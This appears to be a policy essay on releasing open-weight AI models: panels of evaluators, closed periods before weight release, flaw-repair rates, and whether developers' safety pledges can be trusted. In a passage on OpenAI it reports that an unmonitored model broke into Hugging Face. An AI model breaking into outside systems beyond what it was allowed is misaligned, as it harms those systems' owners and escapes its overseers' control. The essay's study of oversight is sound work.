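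How the panel's testers are paid also matters. Anthropic's federal draft would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. It would also let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's California letter offers a better model, where companies pay into a state-run fund that pays the auditors.

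Testers could save time if they already knew the model when a dispute began. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules that include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could tell a panel within hours which tests the company had run and which it had skipped, though after a year among the company's staff they might be less willing to criticise it.

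### Rival firms that already rule on disputed events

The credit derivatives market has long let rivals settle disputes. A credit default swap works like insurance. The buyer pays regular fees, and the seller pays out if a borrower fails to meet its debts. It can be unclear whether that has happened, for example when a government persuades its creditors to accept less. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees have decided the question for the whole market, so the two sides of each contract do not have to settle it separately.

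The members are banks that deal in these contracts and investment firms that use them, and many have money at stake in the result. The industry has been overhauling the committees' governance since the mid-2020s, so some details may have changed. Before the overhaul, a full committee had ten dealers and five investment firms with votes, and most important questions needed 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15. The dealers therefore needed at least two investment firms to agree with them to decide such a question. The committee published how each member had voted.

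If neither answer got 80% of the committee's votes, three outside experts reviewed the question. The closer the vote, the more easily the experts could overturn it. All three had to disagree with the majority to overturn an 11 to 4 vote, but two were enough if the vote was 8 to 7. Reviews have been rare because members have usually reached 80%.

The committees rule only on what has happened so far, so an early ruling does not prevent a different one later. On 1 March 2012, during the Greek debt crisis, the European committee ruled unanimously that Greece's planned debt exchange had not yet triggered the contracts. Eight days later, after Greece had used new legal powers to force the exchange on unwilling creditors, the committee ruled unanimously that it had. A panel on AI could likewise clear one version of a model without clearing later ones, or reopen a case before publication if someone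 found a better way to fine-tune the model.

The comparison with swap committees has limits. If a committee makes a mistake, the wrong firms lose money, and somebody could in principle repay them. The committees also work largely from public information, such as announcements and debt contracts, while the most important evidence about an unpublished model is private.

The members' incentives differ even more. A bank that gains from a broad definition of default this month may lose from it next month, when it is on the other side of a contract, so it has some reason to want consistent rulings. A company that sells only closed models would gain whenever the panel withheld an open-weight model. Open-weight developers are more like the banks, since each will eventually want approval for its own model, but they might go easy on one another in the hope of the same treatment later.

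Rival developers should therefore not decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they could use public evidence to settle narrower questions, such as whether an equivalent open-weight model is already widely available. If one is, that could justify an exception to an absolute threshold. A committee of open-weight developers, closed developers and security specialists could vote on availability under the 80% rule, and refer the question to outside reviewers if it could not agree.

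## Releasing weights after a closed period

Even after a model has passed every test, its developer may be wise to wait before publishing the weights. During a closed period, people can use the model only through access that the developer controls, so the developer can still change its mind. An agreement that requires a closed period must also specify what ends it.

### Four ways to end the wait

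The simplest design is a fixed delay, such as 90 days of controlled access before publication. Other parties can check compliance from the dates alone. However, once the delay ends, the developer only has to upload the files, regardless of what it learned during the delay. The same delay must also cover very different models, and 90 days may be pointless for a small translation model and far too short for one that can break into company networks.

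The delay could instead last until closed models are a set distance ahead. Some AI researchers have called for enforced gaps, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights. A required gap of 90 days would have delayed the release by another 26 days, and a gap of 180 days by another 116. To end the delay, the developer has to show that the gap exists, which is fairly easy with public test scores.

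However, this design makes the release depend on competitors. A company could delay a rival's open-weight release by keeping its best closed model private. If closed developers slowed down for safety reasons, a gap measured in ability might never open. A stronger closed model also doesn't make the open-weight one safer, and the gap is only a rough sign that defenders have had time to prepare.

A third design measures the preparation directly. For example, the parties could agree that a developer may publish a model with strong hacking abilities once maintainers have repaired 90% of the serious flaws the model can find in a list of widely used programs. The developer then has to produce evidence about other people's software, which someone independent has to confirm. This condition fits the purpose of waiting best, but the developer can't order volunteers to repair their code, so it might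 wait for years.

Finally, the developer can widen access in stages, as Thinking Machines Lab proposes, from a monitored service to hosted fine-tuning and only then to published weights. This is the most demanding option for the developer, which has to make and justify a new decision at the end of every stage. The developer can also pause or stop partway, keeping a model at the fine-tuning stage permanently or publishing its weights years later because defences have improved.

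In a staged release, a company that judges its own evidence can nearly always find that the evidence supports the next step. An agreement could reduce this problem by combining a minimum wait, a list of what the developer must learn or help repair during the wait, and a decision at the end that outsiders can challenge.

### Dates that arrive automatically

An agreement to publish a model's weights after 90 days commits the developer to publishing as well as waiting. Customers will plan around the date, and a developer that finds something worrying on day 80 can act on it only by breaking a public commitment. Anyone else who wants to stop the release will have to do so before the date. As the earlier example of the value of waiting showed, a developer that waits and then publishes regardless does worse than one that publishes at once.

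"No earlier than 90 days" is safer wording because it lets the developer keep withholding the model. But a developer could then advertise open weights and delay the release indefinitely. The agreement could therefore set a date for deciding whether to release the weights, with published reasons, instead of a release date.

Some software companies use licences that automatically become open-source on a set date, and these work well. Under the Business Source License, introduced by the database company MariaDB, anyone can read and modify a program's code, but commercial use is limited. Each version switches to an ordinary open-source licence on a stated date, no more than four years after its publication. Sentry's Functional Source License shortens the wait to two years. A company can protect its sales while a version is new, and customers know they will eventually be free to use that version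 as they like.

Customers can rely on the switch because they already have the code, and the licence grants the later permission in advance. The company doesn't have to act when the date arrives and can't easily prevent the change. A closed period for a dangerous model protects people only while outsiders don't have the files, so the developer has to withhold them. Publishing the weights under a licence that limits commercial use for four years would delay honest companies but still give criminals the model from the first day.

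A developer could imitate the automatic switch by giving the weights to a third party with instructions to publish them on a certain date. But that would create another copy that could be stolen, and the developer could no longer reconsider. A more useful rule to borrow for agreements would be that each version has its own closed period. Otherwise, a developer could host a weak early version for 90 days and then publish a much stronger one under the same name.

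Without such a mechanism, a release schedule depends on the company still wanting to follow it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, has a mixed record. In March 2024 Musk announced that xAI would open its first Grok model within a week, and it did so six days later. In August 2025 xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, and Musk promised to do the same with Grok 3 within six months (Jiang, *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*). When the six months were nearly over, Musk was asked whether Grok 3 would become open and answered "Yes" (TechBriefly, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, 2026).

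The Grok 3 weights did not appear on schedule, and by early December 2026 xAI's public repositories still held only older models. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises Reddit users' complaints about the missed date. Musk has since announced a new plan to open a model with half a trillion parameters by the end of the year, according to Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*.

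The earlier release also came with restrictions. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry, xAI provided the weights under its own licence and gave no information about the training data.

The missed date probably did no harm to safety, since Grok 3 launched in February 2025 and much stronger models are now freely available. But xAI opened its models when that suited the company, and a developer like that could as easily shorten a closed period as extend it. If a closed period is meant to protect the public, someone outside the company has to be able to enforce it.

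### What the time is for

During a closed period, the developer can watch how people use the model. Casper and colleagues recommend increasing access gradually so that a developer can look for unexpected uses, study possible harms and adjust its safeguards and release plans. For example, the developer might learn from the logs that fraudsters are using the model in a way no tester had imagined.

Monitoring reveals common misuse much better than rare misuse. Suppose that one user in 100,000 would attempt something catastrophic, and that 50,000 people use the service before the weights are released. The expected number of attempts is 0.5, and there is about a 61% chance that the developer sees none. A month without any attempts would therefore be very weak evidence that the danger is low.

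An announced release date makes the logs even less informative. Users of hosted fine-tuning may have little reason to disguise harmful data, but a careful criminal would have good reason to avoid the service if they could soon use the same model privately. The developer would mostly see impatient or careless users. This is another reason to leave the date open until the evidence has been collected.

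The closed period can also give people outside the company time to prepare. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why such time tends to exist. As training becomes more efficient, reaching any given level of ability costs less, so more groups can afford it. But the same improvements help the biggest spenders, who usually reach new abilities first. Society therefore sees a dangerous ability while few organisations have it, and can build defences before it spreads.

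Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She argued that governments could not permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading without very intrusive controls, and would do better to use the time before it spread to prepare. That might mean repairing software to guard against hacking, or screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment to guard against biological threats.

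On this account, the adaptation period starts when any developer first demonstrates the ability, usually with a closed model. An open-weight developer's own closed period adds to the existing delay. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, so a 30-day closed period would lengthen the adaptation period by only about 15%. The extra month will probably not protect defenders who have done nothing for six months, and it may hardly be needed if they have been working hard.

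The exception is an open-weight model that does something dangerous before any closed model does. Defenders have had no warning, so the closed period is all the time they have to adapt. An agreement could allow for this by counting the closed period from the first public demonstration of an ability. If the period were six months, a developer six months behind the first demonstration would wait briefly or not at all, while a developer that was first would wait the full six months.

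### Staged releases in practice

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 was the best-known early staged release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November. OpenAI staged the release by model size, whereas in a closed period today the developer usually offers the full model as a hosted service.

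OpenAI used the nine months fairly well. It worked with outside researchers to study how convincing people found GPT-2's text, and it built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, but it seems more likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, since nothing much went wrong after the full release either.

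Staging the release also didn't stop others from publishing a similar model. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI finished its staged release, two researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full-sized model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. A developer can't rely on replication being too expensive for others, even if its own model cost far more to develop.

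Mira Murati, who worked at OpenAI at the time, now runs Thinking Machines, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports. The company has used short closed periods for two of its models. It previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 while testing continued, and announced the weights on 30 July in *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), after its tests of the Inkling models had found little added risk.

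The company applied the plan more explicitly to its next generation. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on 5 November, people could at first use the new model only through Tinker, the company's service for running and fine-tuning models. Users could train their own versions but could not download them until the company published the weights. Customers could therefore start work while the company still had control. Some people had already used early versions of the model, which Thinking Machines had tested on a coding tool under the name Fledge-Alpha.

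Thinking Machines said it intended to publish the weights "next week", after external safety testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It set this timetable before the testers had finished, so it seems to have expected good results. It may already have had strong preliminary ones, and the word "intend" left it room to change course. But a week is enough to finish a set of tests and much too short for defenders to fix anything. Under the company's own plan, a release is safe only if the model itself is safe and defenders are ready.

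The company would reply, with some justification, that Inkling 2 Small is well behind the best models, so defenders have already had time to prepare for what it can do. The plan will face a harder test when the company has a model that leads the field in a dangerous capability.

### How long repairs take

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, can be used to estimate how long repairs take. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws found by AI. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

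By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws. If the repairs took place over roughly seven months, the average pace was 31 a month. The length of closed period needed to finish a list of repairs is

*T* = *N* / *r*,

where *N* is the number of flaws to fix and *r* is the number fixed each month. The answer depends greatly on what one assumes about each.

| Assumption | Time needed |
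|---|---|
| Maintainers fix all 4,866 flaws at 31 a month | About 13 years |
| Maintainers fix all of them ten times as fast | About 16 months |
| Maintainers fix only the most dangerous 5% (243 flaws) at 31 a month | About 8 months |
| Maintainers fix only the most dangerous 5%, ten times as fast | About 24 days |

These figures assume that nobody reports any new flaws, but the ledger gained more than 5,000 entries over the same seven months, or about 726 a month. At that rate, maintainers would have to work more than 23 times as fast to stop the list from growing. An agreement that made developers wait until maintainers had cleared such a list would in effect ban the release.

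The situation is probably better than the count suggests. Maintainers may fix flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and a company that repaired its own product privately might never have added the flaw. Some of the reports were no doubt recent. Security researchers conventionally give a maintainer about 90 days before they publish a flaw, so a two-month-old report with no fix isn't necessarily a failure. But a fix protects only the users who install it, and hospitals and factories often take months to do so.

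The figures still suggest that a short closed period achieves little by itself. At 31 repairs a month, Moonshot's twelve days would have allowed about a dozen. A longer closed period would have to last years to make much difference at that pace. The table shows much greater gains from choosing the most dangerous flaws and repairing them faster. An agreement could therefore require a developer to help with repairs during the closed period by paying maintainers, supplying tested fixes with its reports, and ranking the flaws by how easily an attacker could use them. A developer that did so could reasonably ask for a shorter wait.

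None of this applies directly to biology, where nobody can fix the weakness by updating software. A release condition based on defences would have to use another measure, such as the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders, and progress might be even slower.

### Theft, rivals and excluded defenders

A longer closed period gives thieves more time to steal the weights. If the chance of theft is 1% a month, it is about 3% over three months and 11% over a year. The real chance is unknown, but it probably rises as more partners get copies. An undetected theft could be worse than an early release, because the thief would have the model while defenders still believed they had months to prepare.

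Even a careful staged release can end in a leak. In its 2024 comments to NTIA, Hugging Face listed Meta's LLaMA alongside GPT-2 as an example of weights released in stages. The research-only LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after Meta announced it. Developers avoid this risk when they give outside defenders access through a monitored service instead of sending them the weights.

Rivals can also make the wait pointless by publishing an equivalent model first, as the Brown researchers did with GPT-2. Hugging Face observed in 2024 that every recent prominent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one. For example, GPT-3 was available only as a service in 2021. By the end of 2022, Meta and the research project BigScience had both published the weights of similar large models. Hugging Face added that the delay before a comparable open model appeared varied with computing costs,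 access to data and other factors, so nobody could predict it reliably.

An agreement could end a closed period early if an equivalent open-weight model became widely available. The developer should have to prove the equivalence first, as it would for an exception to a capability threshold. Otherwise, a rumour that a rival was about to publish could become a reason to release early.

A closed period can also leave many defenders without the model. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI limited its cybersecurity model GPT-5.4-Cyber to a vetted group, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026). In June, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving each customer's access, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

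Lists like these tend to favour large American companies that the developer or the government already knows. They may leave out a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a hospital in Brazil. If the developer then releases the weights, these defenders get the model on the same day as attackers. The attackers can start using it at once, while the hospital still has to find someone who knows how.

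Opening access to everyone during the closed period would defeat its purpose. As Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges, defenders need capable models to prepare, but every expansion of access adds people who could misuse them. One answer is to admit more kinds of users without greatly increasing their number. Hugging Face suggested letting an independent organisation approve access for specific research projects. An agreement could create a similar body to admit security teams and maintainers from every participating country, so that neither the developer nor its government alone decided who counted as a defender.

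### Should open models stay behind the frontier?

If every developer observed closed periods, the best open-weight models would always be somewhat behind the best closed ones. AI Frontiers argues against accepting this. It noted in August 2025 that American companies were settling on keeping their most capable models closed and releasing the weights of weaker ones. OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than GPT-5, a closed model that OpenAI released two days later, and Meta had cited new safety concerns as a reason to withhold some future models.

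AI Frontiers warns that this pattern could leave everyone who needs a capable model dependent on a few large companies, without the inspection, adaptation and privacy that open weights allow. By then, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, which shows the demand for adaptation.

AI Frontiers holds that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Security companies that repair flaws and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons, among others, can often reduce the danger. In August 2025, AI Frontiers judged that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages.

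That judgement is now harder to defend for hacking, given what Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro can do. The claim that others will repair the flaws also looks weaker in light of the Glasswing figures. Security companies and maintainers can reduce the risk, but so far they have needed far more time than any open-weight developer has given them.

The objection about dependence is more persuasive, but it applies mainly to a permanent gap. A hospital that gets a model three months late can still run it privately, study it and modify it for years. During the wait, hosted fine-tuning would let many users adapt the model, though not those who cannot send their data to the developer. A delay does more harm when models improve quickly, because a business using three-month-old weights may lose customers to one that pays for the newest closed model.

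The two sides are closer on procedure than on principle. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement that developers get outside evaluations before a release, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons. A staged release could include all three steps. The two sides still disagree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. AI Frontiers would publish the weights, while a cautious agreement would require developers to wait.

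An agreement could avoid delaying most open-weight releases by requiring a closed period only for models that are within the safety margin of a capability threshold, or more capable than every closed model in a dangerous field. During a closed period, the developer would have to state which repairs or evidence it was waiting for and publish its progress every month.

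## How believable a pledge not to release is

Shared tests, thresholds and closed periods all depend on what a developer does once it has a model ready to publish. By then, months or years may have passed since it promised to hold back, and it may have more to lose by keeping the promise. Economists call this the commitment problem.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would promise silence, and may mean it, but once free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to something shameful, or even commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The prisoner is better off because he now has a reason to keep his promise, so the kidnapper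 can believe it.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that governments have a similar problem. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People expect the government to prefer protecting houses once they are built, so they build. The announcement fails, even though the government's aims never change, because people can work out what it will want to do later.

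When a developer pledges to withhold dangerous weights, it gives up almost nothing, because the dangerous model usually doesn't exist yet. By release day, the developer has spent the training money and customers are waiting, while the harm is still only a possibility. The pledge may even have made publishing more attractive, because if rivals have held back in return, a developer that breaks its word has the market for the strongest open-weight model to itself.

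Circumstances also change in the meantime:

- New investors may expect a return. Yicai reported in November 2026 that 31 backers had emerged in a large DeepSeek funding round, though its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control. DeepSeek published its risk policy two weeks later.
- A rival may publish a similar model, so that holding back costs customers and protects fewer people.
- The people who made the pledge may leave or lose influence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
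- A government may want the model released. In their November essay for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman observed that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A government that saw open-weight models as a national asset could press a developer to publish.

### When repeated dealings are enough

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if nobody defected. If developers faced this choice only once, a pledge with nothing to enforce it would be worthless. But they release models repeatedly, so a developer that breaks its word can lose the benefits of later cooperation.

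Suppose each developer gains *b* in every period in which all of them keep the agreement. The gain might come from shared test results, less pressure to rush, and a lower chance of a disaster that leads governments to ban open weights. A developer that breaks its pledge makes a single gain, *g*, and the others stop cooperating for good from the next period. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the developer gives to the next period compared with the present one. By breaking the pledge, it loses

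*δb* + *δ*²*b* + *δ*³*b* + … = *δb* / (1 − *δ*),

so it keeps the pledge if *g* is no larger than that. With *b* = 1, the largest gain it can resist is 9 if *δ* is 0.9, but only 1 if *δ* is 0.5.

The developer must also consider whether the agreement will last. If there is a 30% chance each period that a rival will end it anyway, the weight the developer gives the next period falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The largest gain it can resist is then 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7.

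| Chance each period that a rival ends the agreement | Largest resistible gain, *δ* = 0.9 | Largest resistible gain, *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

A patient developer can therefore break its pledge only because it distrusts the others. Even a 10% chance that the agreement will collapse more than halves the largest gain the developer would forgo to keep its pledge. A developer that believed the next model would decide the contest would have a *δ* near zero, and almost any gain would tempt it to break its pledge.

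Slow rulings weaken the pledge further. If the other parties need an extra period to establish that a release was a breach, the figure of 1.7 falls to about 1.1. Even if the condition is met, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because a developer that expects all the others to publish has good reason to publish too.

One advantage of a pledge not to release weights is that it is much less tempting to break than a pledge to stop training altogether. The developer can still sell access to the withheld model, so breaking the pledge would gain it only the extra value of publishing.

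### What irreversibility changes

In the ordinary version of the game, the other players can withhold the benefits of cooperation from a cheat. But publishing dangerous weights may destroy most of those benefits immediately. Suppose cooperation has a total benefit of 1, of which 0.6 comes from keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation and 0.4 from things like shared test results. The first developer to publish destroys the 0.6 for everyone, itself included, so the others can threaten to withhold only the remaining 0.4.

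The others also have less reason to keep their own pledges. They now have only 0.4 to lose each period, so the largest gain from publishing that they would give up falls from 9 to 3.6 if the agreement is stable, and from 1.7 to about 0.7 if there is a 30% chance of collapse. A developer that expects a rival to publish soon can anticipate this and decide to publish first.

The threat to stop cooperating if one developer breaks the pledge may not be believable. To carry it out, the other developers would have to publish dangerous models themselves, which would hurt the public and probably those developers too. A developer considering a breach can guess that the others will hesitate. They would do better to threaten a penalty they would be willing to impose, such as a fine or the loss of a bond.

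Players in an ordinary repeated game can forgive an accident and start again, but if a developer releases a dangerous model by mistake, the weights stay public even if the other parties forgive the developer. Suppose five developers each publish two models a year, and each release has a 1% chance of being an honest mistake that puts a dangerous model into circulation. Over five years and 50 releases, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 40%.

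### Anthropic's promise to pause

Closed developers have made the most detailed pledges, and Anthropic's has one of the longest records. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied required safeguards to levels of AI capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In 2024 Anthropic described its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

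Anthropic's early revisions were small, but two of them loosened a rule at about the time it became demanding. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) recounts that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days past the three-month interval it had set. The next version of the policy allowed six months, which was sensible because rushed tests tend to be poor. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

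The main change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

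Anthropic (2026) gave fuller reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that by the time the trials finished, stronger models were available. Governments had moved towards promoting growth and competitiveness. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

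That last argument is serious, and it also applies to weights when a rival is about to publish an equivalent model. But Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The employee accepts that many people had understood the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replies that Anthropic's staff had never described the commitment as conditional on other companies, and calls the change "massive". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy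 v3*, reports that some observers now consider such commitments by any lab worthless.

Anthropic's defence is probably right about the wording, which should worry anyone drafting an agreement. Anthropic revised the policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026. It promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date", so outsiders may learn of a change on the day it takes effect. A developer with the same right could remove a promise to withhold a model and publish the weights on the same day.

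### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025 it replaced this rule with one that lets it deploy a model with "High" capability if its leaders, advised by an internal safety group, decide that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Both rules take safeguards into account, so they may differ less than they seem to.

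The clause that lets OpenAI respond to a rival's high-risk release loosened the framework more clearly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that after such a release "we may adjust our requirements". It explains that the release could raise the general level of risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, and check its effect on overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

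These limits are reasonable for a hosted service but suit open weights poorly, because OpenAI could rarely show that its published weights were better protected than a rival's. Read strictly, the clause would almost never justify publishing weights that OpenAI would otherwise have withheld, but OpenAI decides how strictly to read it.

Fortune (2025) noted that the clause attracted criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, makes a more basic objection, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

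OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached "Critical", the top level of danger. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still describing the update as work to come, though it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

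On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI took its threshold seriously enough to accept real delays, but it was working out what the threshold required after the model existed.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its position on open weights several times since 2024, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg predicted that its open Llama models would soon be the most advanced in the industry. He had allowed for exceptions, saying that Meta would not open a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

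In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg still promised new open models. Meta later launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model too, but five days after that, on 10 August, it committed to publishing the model's weights, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Zuckerberg now complained of American "restrictions" that helped "foreign labs", in the words of *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

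Meta published the weights 66 days later (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The company said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). But Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

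None of this broke a formal pledge, because Zuckerberg's statements were loose enough to fit every decision. Meta may have had honest safety reasons throughout, but it also had commercial ones. Patience sees the return to open weights mainly as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware the company does not control. When Meta has both safety and commercial reasons to keep a model closed, outsiders cannot tell which led to the decision, or whether Meta would still withhold the model if publishing became more profitable.

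### Making a pledge harder to break

Precise public terms, such as a capability threshold that testers can apply, let outsiders recognise a breach. But Anthropic's experience shows a drawback of precision, since tests go out of date and rules written years ahead may not suit later models. A developer therefore needs some way to change its terms.

A developer's power to weaken its pledge would be less dangerous if it had to give notice first. Suppose it must give six months' notice, and the gain from publishing a particular model halves every three months as rivals catch up. A gain of 4 would shrink to 1 by the time the new terms took effect. In the earlier example with a 30% chance of collapse, the developer would give in to a gain of 4 but could resist a gain of 1.

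Outside auditors can check whether a developer keeps its promises. Anthropic commissions a review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers look at procedure, not at whether its decisions were safe. It also promises a full outside review of its risk reports when they cover highly capable models and leave out important information. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism. But they get the report after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. For an open-weight model, the review would have to finish before the weights are published.

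A pledge not to release is more believable if people who do not profit from a release must approve it, because they can stop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision about risk. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve. Open-weight developers often use that argument, so the same rule would require trustees to approve many of their releases. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers.

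Few open-weight developers have anything similar. DeepSeek's committee consists of staff and managers. Patience reports that Meta has announced an independent board to govern model releases. The board's value will depend on who appoints its members and whether they can block a release that Zuckerberg wants.

Protected whistleblowers can reveal what a developer hides from its auditors. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, offers more than one recipient for these reports, and promises not to retaliate or use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI also has a procedure for employees who suspect a violation. But these channels lead mostly to the company's own executives and board. An employee who learns on Monday that a dangerous model will be published on Friday needs a way to reach an outside institute that can request an interim hold, and legal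 protection for doing so.

A developer can also bind itself by giving other people rights that publication would violate. It could write the trustees' veto into its charter and require the trustees' consent to remove it. It could sell hosting companies an exclusive two-year licence to a withheld model, so that publishing the weights would breach those contracts. A technical lock is harder to arrange because the developer needs a working copy of the weights to run its own service. Deleting the weights is the surest method. It makes little sense for a valuable model, but a company that has trained a safer version could delete the more dangerous one.

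### What earlier restraint proves

A developer that has already given up money for safety seems more likely to do so again. OpenAI has delayed training, and it estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. According to Lotz, both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

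These sacrifices are better evidence than a press release, but a developer that intends to break its pledge later may also make them to look trustworthy. If such a developer gains 3 units from being trusted, it will accept a delay that loses it 1. Only restraint that loses it more than 3 would distinguish it from a sincere developer. A company trying to reassure investors and regulators might well find a short pause worthwhile.

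Withholding weights is an especially weak signal of commitment to safety, because developers often do it to protect their sales. An open-weight developer would give stronger evidence by also keeping a dangerous model off its paid service, or by waiting for a safety test while a rival took its customers.

Critics can also object that a pledge proves little until a developer has had a model that was both dangerous and profitable to publish. Liu raises this doubt about DeepSeek, whose policy was a day old at the time. Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere. If it publishes ten harmless models in full compliance with its pledge, they should still think 50%, because an insincere developer would have done the same. Now suppose it withholds a model that four out of five insincere developers would have published. The chance that it is sincere rises to

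0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83%.

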